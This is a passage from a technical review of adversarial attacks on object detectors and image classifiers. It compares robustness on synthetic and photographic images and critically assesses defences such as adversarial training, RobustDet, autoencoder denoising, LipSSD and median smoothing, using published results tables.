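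Image generators can also leave faint regular patterns in their images, and a detector trained on those images may learn to rely on the patterns. An attack that disturbs them would then do extra damage on generated images that it wouldn't do on photographs. One way to check for this is to pass the photographs through the generator with as little change as possible and attack the reconstructions.

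Label errors can also differ between the two sets, because annotators overlook objects and simulators label objects that are hidden from view. Checking a sample from each set by the same rules would at least show how large the difference is.

### Easier images or weaker detectors?

A researcher can test whether synthetic images are easier to attack than real ones by using the same detector on both sets. Testing whether training on synthetic images makes a detector easier to attack requires detectors trained on different data, the same test images, and new perturbations computed for each detector. Comparing a detector trained and tested on renders with one trained and tested on photographs changes both the training data and the test images, so their effects can't be separated.

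The best evidence on how training data affects robustness comes from image classifiers. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues attacked models trained on photographs and models trained on images from diffusion generators. The test images were photographs from ImageNet, a standard classification dataset. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and an ε of only 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

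| Model | Training images | Clean | Attacked | Share kept | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 80.1 | 16.7 | 20.9 | 63.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Generated | 42.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 41.6 |
| ViT-B | Photographs | 76.8 | 20.5 | 26.6 | 56.3 |
| ViT-B | Generated | 51.0 | 5.1 | 9.9 | 45.9 |
| CLIP | Photographs | 68.3 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 62.0 |
| CLIP | Generated | 55.1 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 53.1 |
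| MoCo v3 | Photographs | 76.7 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 67.6 |
| SynCLR | Generated | 80.5 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 74.3 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that models trained on generated images are much more vulnerable, based on the share of accuracy each model keeps under attack. In percentage points, the first three models trained on photographs lost more accuracy than their counterparts trained on generated images, because they started higher. The conclusion still looks right, since the ResNet-50 trained on generated images started at 42.9% and couldn't lose 63 points, and the attack left it with almost no accuracy.

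SynCLR, which learned its features from generated images, starts with higher accuracy than MoCo v3, which learned from photographs, but has lower accuracy after the attack. Both models learned without labels, and the researchers then trained a final layer for each on real photographs. The training method matters too, since MAE also learned its features from photographs but kept only 2 per cent of its accuracy, less than any of the models trained on generated images.

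In one experiment, mixing photographs with generated images removed the disadvantage of training on generated images alone. Under FGSM, CLIP models trained on 371 million images kept 12 per cent of their accuracy when the training images were photographs, 4 per cent when they were generated and 12 per cent when they were a mixture.

Singh and colleagues did not test object detectors. Their result makes it plausible that a detector trained only on generated images would be easier to attack. But the result may not carry over, because a detector also has to place boxes and separate objects from background, and its training images usually contain many objects.

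An older experiment on traffic signs suggests the opposite. In *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*, Jin and Rinard (2020) trained one classifier on real photographs of German signs and another on synthetic images made from a single drawing of each sign. They then used PGD to change only the background around the sign. As the perturbation budget grew, the accuracy of the classifier trained on photographs fell quickly and eventually reached 0, while the classifier trained on synthetic images stayed much more accurate.

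The robustness of Jin and Rinard's classifier probably didn't come from its synthetic training images. Their method also included adversarial training and deliberately difficult backgrounds, and synthetic training without the full method was not robust when the attacker could change the background without limit. The test images were also synthetic, which put the classifier trained on photographs at a disadvantage even before the attack. Singh and colleagues tested on photographs, which favoured the classifier trained on photographs. In both studies, the more robust classifier was the one tested on the kind of image it had trained on, so a fair test has to attack every model on both kinds.

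### The closest studies of detectors

A limited search found no study that attacks the same detector on matched photographs and synthetic images. The search included driving scenes but did not specifically target aerial or infrared images, so such a study may exist. Without one, there is no good basis for claiming that synthetic images are easier or harder to attack than photographs.

Several papers come close to comparing original and synthetic sets under the same attack. *PBCAT* (2025) tests person detectors on a photographic set and a synthetic set, but it uses a printed-patch attack on the first and clothing textures on the second. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, attack three detectors with the DCI camouflage textures, but only in simulation.

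*A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024) compares real and simulated versions of an attack that uses electromagnetic signals to put coloured strips into a camera's images. In both versions, detectors lost more mAP as the number of strips grew, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the versions. That doesn't prove they are equivalent, since a small test can miss a real difference. The comparison is between two ways of producing the attack, not between real and synthetic scenes.

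The aerial study by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues has the most useful design. The researchers optimised a texture that hides cars from the three detectors trained on PyTorch3D images, then rendered the same scenes in both PyTorch3D and Blender with ordinary, adversarial and random textures. However, they did not attack photographs, and they visibly repainted the cars rather than making small pixel perturbations.

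Their success rate follows individual cars from the clean image to the attacked one:

success rate = (cars newly missed − cars newly found) / cars found in the clean image

If a detector finds 80 of 100 cars before an attack, and afterwards misses 50 of those 80 but finds 6 it had previously missed, the attack's success rate is (50 − 6) / 80, or 55 per cent.

With no limits on the texture, the success rate was 95.8 per cent in PyTorch3D and 70.0 per cent in Blender, so the PyTorch3D images look more vulnerable. Measured by AP, the Blender images look more vulnerable, with a loss of 63.2 points compared with 51.0 in PyTorch3D. Using proportional loss doesn't resolve the conflict, because Blender also had the lower clean scores and so its proportional loss is larger too.

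This is probably because the success rate uses a fixed confidence threshold and AP doesn't. In PyTorch3D, the attack seems to have pushed most cars below the threshold but left their boxes ranked above much of the background. In Blender, the thousands of empty images gave false detections many more chances to outrank the weakened boxes.

An unrestricted random texture lowered AP by only 0.2 points in PyTorch3D but by 13.7 in Blender. Subtracting these drops leaves 50.8 and 49.5 points, respectively, for the adversarial pattern, so most of the apparent difference in AP between the renderers came from repainting the cars at all.

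Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also ran the detectors trained on photographs on the attacked Blender scenes. This test can't show which training data make a detector more robust, because the textures came from an attack on the other three detectors.

The construction-site images of Benkedadra and colleagues would suit a proper four-way test. Each diffusion image is paired with a photograph and reuses its bounding boxes, so classes, object sizes and layout already match closely. Researchers would still have to check that the generator kept every worker and machine in place, hold some of the pairs out of training, and attack both images in each pair with the same settings.

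## Training on perturbed sets and testing defended detectors

Perturbed images can also go into a detector's training set. Adversarial training shows the detector attacked images with their correct annotations, so that it learns to find the dog despite the perturbation. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, write the goal as a min-max problem. With an L∞ budget, it is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, θ, y) ]

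where E is the average over the training images. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on its results.

1. Take a batch of images and compute a perturbation δ for each, usually with PGD and the detector's current weights.
2. Change the weights slightly to lower the loss on the attacked images.
3. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations for the new weights.

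With 20 PGD steps, each training step needs about 21 forward and backward passes instead of one. Perturbing the training set once and reusing it throughout training takes less compute. However, the detector then learns to resist perturbations computed against its old weights, which is an easier task than the one in the formula.

### Which loss to attack during training

A perturbation that raises either the class loss or the box loss harms both class scores and box positions. However, *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) found that the gradients of the two losses only partly agree. For example, if brightening a pixel by one unit raises the class loss by 0.6 but lowers the box loss by 0.5, an attack on their sum gains only 0.1 from that pixel.

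One training method computes two perturbations for each image, one to raise the class loss and one to raise the box loss, and trains the detector on whichever gives the higher total loss. For example, if the class attack produces a class loss of 2.6 and a box loss of 0.7, the total is 3.3. If the box attack produces 1.5 and 1.4, the total is 2.9, so the detector trains on the image from the class attack.

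An attack that maximizes the total loss can still neglect some objects. In a photograph of ten people and one dog, each with a loss of 0.5, the people account for 91 per cent of the total, so the attack concentrates on them. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) introduced CWAT, which balances the attack across classes. Averaging within each class first, for example, would give the dog as much weight as all the people together. CWAT also caps the loss of each task. A class loss of −log p has no upper limit, so without a cap it can far exceed the box loss.

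*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) also keeps only one of the two perturbations. It uses separate batch normalisation, which rescales features using their average and spread, for clean images, class attacks and box attacks. Attacking the total loss, with separate normalisation for clean and attacked images, did no better than attacking the class loss alone.

### Separate weights for clean and attacked images

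Early adversarial training made detectors much less accurate on clean images. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, traced this to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. They found that training an adversarially robust SSD further on either kind raised its loss on most images of the other kind.

The RobustDet detector uses different weights for different images. A separate network, the discriminator, takes the image as input and outputs a set of probabilities. Each convolution then uses a mixture of several filters, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose there are two filters, and one entry is 0.5 in the first and −0.3 in the second. The mixed entry is 0.42 for a clean image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and −0.14 for an attacked image with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

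The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images. The class attack uses PGD on the classification loss, and the box attack uses PGD on the localization loss. These are historical results for SSD, a detector from 2015.

| Training | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Class attacks only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
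| Box attacks only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| Zhang and Wang | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 50.3 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 52.0 |
| RobustDet with reconstruction | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 56.6 |

The last version also trains the detector's features so that another network can rebuild the clean image from them. Oddly, training on class attacks protected better against box attacks than training on box attacks did, and vice versa.

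RobustDet's lead on clean images is probably smaller than it looks, because RobustDet leaves out batch normalisation, while Zhang and Wang's original SSD had it. When Lébé and colleagues retrained SSD with Zhang and Wang's method, they got a clean mAP of 46.6 with batch normalisation and 64.1 without it.

The design also did much worse on another detector. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, put RobustDet's convolutions into a Faster R-CNN for driving scenes. Clean mAP fell from 30.2 to 19.8, while mAP under PGD with an ε of 16 rose only from 0.18 to 6.2. They were comparing it with their own defence, and acknowledge that better training settings might help.

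The discriminator is also a new target. Dong and colleagues trained it to produce clearly different outputs for clean and attacked images, and without that training mAP under the class attack fell from 41.5 to 37.3. But their tests used attacks on the detector's losses, and an attacker could add a term that makes the discriminator's output for an attacked image resemble its output for a clean one.

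Another approach keeps the detector's design unchanged but starts from a backbone already trained on adversarial images. Winter and colleagues describe this as highly effective. This is consistent with the evidence from transfer attacks, where the features mattered more than the output stage.

### Fine-tuning on OSFD, CAA and EBAD images

Winter and colleagues asked which attacks make the best training images. They fine-tuned two COCO-trained detectors on perturbed PASCAL VOC images, YOLOv3 for 50 epochs (passes through the set) and Faster R-CNN for 20. They almost certainly computed the perturbations only once. Computing new OSFD perturbations for about 5,000 images in each of 50 epochs, at 44 seconds per image, would take four months on one graphics processor.

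These are the results for YOLOv3, as mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The OSFD images come from perturbations computed on YOLOv3.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 10 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
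| EBAD, ε = 10 | 75.4 | 38.1 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 66.2 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 73.0 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on one attack often helps against others. For example, the detector trained on CAA images scored 53.0 on OSFD images, although its training set contained none. The same kind of training helped Faster R-CNN less, giving a score of 38.0. Phantom Sponges adds the same pattern to every image, and training on those images almost completely removed the pattern's effect on the detector but helped less against the other attacks.

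The mixed set combines an attack that distorts features with one that changes labels, and each training photograph appears in only one version. Against EBAD at ε = 50, training on the mix scores 64.8, compared with 53.5 for training on OSFD alone, and against OSFD it scores almost as high as OSFD alone. Winter and colleagues conclude that mixing strong attacks beats training on any single one. This holds for the overall balance across attacks, but training on EBAD alone scores higher against EBAD, at 66.0. The order is the same on Faster R-CNN, where the scores against EBAD at this strength are 51.5 for OSFD alone, 62.1 for the mix and 64.5 for EBAD alone.

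EBAD at ε = 50 visibly distorts images, so a detector trained on those images may be learning to handle heavy noise in general. A detector fine-tuned on images with random noise of similar strength would show how much of the gain depends on the adversarial pattern, but the results don't include such a detector.

### How many of the images to perturb

The researchers also replaced part of each perturbed training set with clean images. These are the results for OSFD, with the perturbations computed on the detector in question.

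| Share perturbed | YOLOv3, clean | YOLOv3, OSFD | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.8 | 8.3 | 80.4 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 74.1 | 64.1 | 77.8 | 58.0 |
| 50% | 71.8 | 66.0 | 76.6 | 63.3 |
| 75% | 72.8 | 67.8 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| 100% | 73.5 | 69.1 | 74.5 | 67.4 |

Winter and colleagues recommend perturbing every training image, because including clean images improves clean accuracy only a little and reduces robustness by more. In their example, a YOLOv3 trained on CAA images drops from 53.0 to 23.0 against OSFD when only a quarter of the images are perturbed.

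The OSFD results give about as much support for perturbing a smaller share of the images. On Faster R-CNN, perturbing a quarter of them gave 85 per cent of the full gain against OSFD, with less than half of the loss in clean mAP. On YOLOv3, clean mAP was lowest when half of the images were perturbed, which is hard to explain as a trade-off. This suggests that scores vary by a point or two between training runs, so small differences in these tables may be due to chance.

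### Did the attacks aim at the new weights?

The large gains would mean most if Winter and colleagues had computed new test perturbations for each fine-tuned detector, but the paper doesn't say whether they did. It says only that they tested the detectors against the same set of attacks as before, which could mean the same methods or the same images.

Before fine-tuning, OSFD perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN reduced that detector to 3.4 mAP, while those computed on YOLOv3 reduced it to 7.4. After Faster R-CNN was fine-tuned on OSFD images, the YOLOv3 perturbations did more damage, leaving 65.1 mAP compared with 67.4 for those computed on Faster R-CNN. A new attack with full access to the fine-tuned detector should still do more damage than one computed on YOLOv3.

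Some fine-tuned detectors score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. For example, the YOLOv3 trained on OSFD scores 73.9 under CAA at ε = 10 and 73.5 on clean images. This is weaker evidence, because a detector trained only on perturbed images may detect objects better in such images, even when the perturbations are new.

Fine-tuning on clean images alone more than doubled YOLOv3's mAP under EBAD at ε = 10. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to the closer match between training and test photographs. If that were the whole explanation, clean mAP should probably have risen too, but it stayed at 75.8.

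The other explanation is that the perturbations transfer poorly to the fine-tuned detector. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and a perturbation computed against the old weights may not work on the new ones, much as TOG's perturbations failed on a different implementation of YOLOv3. If so, attacks that transfer poorly should lose the most effectiveness, and they did. Clean fine-tuning added 26.7 points under EBAD and 15.7 under CAA, both at ε = 10, but only 1.7 under OSFD, which transfers best.

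If the test images were perturbed only once, using the original weights, part of every gain may come from the perturbations transferring poorly to the fine-tuned weights rather than from robustness. OSFD training raised the score under EBAD at ε = 10 by 51.6 points, and clean fine-tuning alone accounts for about half of that. Clean fine-tuning can't explain the gain against OSFD, but the detector may have learned to resist perturbations made for its old weights while remaining vulnerable to new ones. Rerunning OSFD on 500 images with the fine-tuned weights would take about six hours and would largely settle whether it resists new perturbations too.

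### Attacking through the defence

The same problem arises when a defence changes the image before it reaches the detector. In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) placed an autoencoder in front of YOLOv5. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, ideally without the perturbation. Theirs has a single compression layer, and they trained it only on clean images of vehicles.

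They attacked 999 COCO photographs with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that graphics artists use for textures such as clouds.

| Images | mAP, averaged over IoU | mAP at 0.50 | mAP at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 28.9 | 48.6 | 30.0 |
| Noise added | 16.4 | 27.8 | 16.8 |
| Noise added, then rebuilt | 17.0 | 30.8 | 16.0 |

The autoencoder recovered 0.6 of the 12.5 points lost on the averaged score, or about 5 per cent. At a threshold of 0.75 it lowered the score further, probably because rebuilding the image blurs the edges that the detector needs to place boxes accurately. The results don't include clean images passed through the autoencoder, so its effect on the score without an attack is unknown.

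Perlin noise doesn't use the detector's gradients, so even this small recovery says little about attacks such as PGD. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. If A(x) is the rebuilt image, that attacker would solve

maximise L(A(x + δ), θ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The layers of this autoencoder all pass gradients back, so PGD can compute the gradient through A and the detector together.

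A two-pixel example shows the difference between an attack that ignores a defence and one that accounts for it. Suppose a defence replaces both pixel values with their average, and the detector's loss has a gradient of (1.2, −0.8). An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 and ignores the defence chooses (8, −8). This would raise the loss by 16 on the undefended detector, but the averaging reduces the change to (0, 0). The gradient computed through the averaging is (0.2, 0.2), so an attacker who accounts for the defence chooses (8, 8). The averaging leaves this change intact, and the loss rises by 3.2. The defence therefore reduces the increase in loss from 16 to 3.2, but a test using only the first attack would show no increase at all.

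If a defence contains a step without useful gradients, such as the rounding in JPEG compression, the attacker can use a straight-through estimator, as Xu and colleagues did for CARLA's renderer.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit adapted an attack to their own defence, which is meant to recognise attacked images rather than repair them. The defence compares the boxes from an object detector with those from a second model that outlines objects. Two boxes match if they have the same label and their IoU is above a threshold such as 0.5. If the detector finds 10 objects, the second model finds 8, and 7 match, then the matched shares are 0.70 for the detector and 0.875 for the second model. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of these shares, 0.78, and a low score marks the image as attacked.

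The adapted attack raises the losses of both models and also rewards similar predictions:

L_total = β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg)

Here L_con measures how similar the two models' predictions are before NMS, and β sets how much that similarity counts.

| Attack | Detector's mAP | Second model's mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
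| On both, ignoring the defence | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, adapted to the defence | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adapted attack made the outputs much more consistent and still ruined both models' performance, but the defence could usually distinguish attacked images from clean ones. Its AUC, the probability that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one, was 0.95 at the highest β reported. This is much better evidence than a test with an attacker unaware of the defence, but it covers only one way of adapting the attack, and the researchers see room for a better attack loss.

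### LipSSD: limiting how fast outputs change

Instead of training on attacks, a designer can limit how strongly the network reacts to any small change. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of K if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂

for every image and every perturbation. The constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that can each double a change could enlarge it 1,024 times, while ten layers with a constant of 1 can't enlarge it at all.

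If K is 1 and the perturbation has an L2 norm of 3, the gap between two class scores can shrink by at most 3 × √2, or about 4.2. A class that leads by 5 therefore stays ahead under any perturbation of that size.

Lébé and colleagues built LipSSD, a version of SSD in which almost every layer of the backbone and the class output has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and one pooling layer has a constant of 3. They left the layers that output box coordinates unconstrained because it isn't clear how well a constrained network can predict such values. LipSSD therefore limits how much the raw class scores can change but not how far the boxes can move, and it guarantees nothing about the final list of detections after thresholds and NMS. They state that they offer no certificate.

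The evidence for LipSSD is experimental. The researchers ran white-box attacks on each model. Because the defence is in the weights, ordinary gradients already pass through it. These are mAP values at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on PASCAL VOC, with an L2 budget of 3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. SLipSSD is a variant with a looser limit.

| Detector | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | DAG | TOG, vanishing |
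|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 7.0 | 19.5 |
| LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 37.4 |

LipSSD loses 22 points on clean images, partly because it can't start from ordinary pretrained weights. On the KITTI driving dataset, clean mAP fell by only 3 points, from 79.8 to 76.8, and mAP under the box attack rose from 27.5 to 70.4.

The budgets are small, however. An L2 norm of 3 spread evenly over a 300 by 300 colour image changes each value by about 1.5 grey levels, while TOG's usual budget allows 8. The KITTI test used an L2 norm of 1 on 1,024 by 1,024 images, which is 0.14 grey levels per value. Rounding to whole grey levels would erase a change that small unless the attacker concentrated it on fewer pixels.

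The constraint can also be combined with adversarial training. With Zhang and Wang's method and an L2 budget of 5, SLipSSD did slightly worse than SSD against the two attacks used in training (13.2 versus 16.8 for the class attack) but better against the other four. Under TOG's mislabelling attack, SLipSSD scored 53.7 and SSD scored 38.4.

### Median smoothing: a guarantee for each box

A certified defence proves that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the output by more than a known amount. According to Winter and colleagues, median smoothing, from 2020, was the first such defence for object detection that works with any detector and needs no retraining. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the detector on each and takes the median of every box coordinate.

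If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the attacker's L2 budget is ε, the median for the attacked image must lie between the 100 × Φ(−ε/σ) and 100 × Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the values for the unattacked image, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the left edge of the dog's box is at pixel 96 at the 31st percentile and at pixel 105 at the 69th, no perturbation within the budget can move the smoothed edge outside that range. Because the percentiles are estimated from a finite sample, the guarantee holds with high probability.

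The smoothing method covers object classes as well as coordinates, but it is slow. Lébé and colleagues note that its inventors ran the detector 2,000 times for one smoothed detection. At 25 milliseconds per run, that takes 50 seconds per image. Formal verification, which calculates bounds on the network's outputs instead of sampling them, has so far covered only small cases, such as detectors for a single object or a runway detector on crops of 128 by 128 pixels.

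A certificate for an L2 budget is also of little use for judging robustness to the L∞ attacks in most of the literature. On a 300 by 300 image, a perturbation that moves every value by 8 grey levels has an L2 norm of about 16 on the scale from 0 to 1. The certificate also guarantees only that the detector's output is stable, not that it is accurate. If the smoothed detector draws the dog's box 30 pixels too far right on the clean image, the certificate only limits how far an attacker can move that misplaced box.
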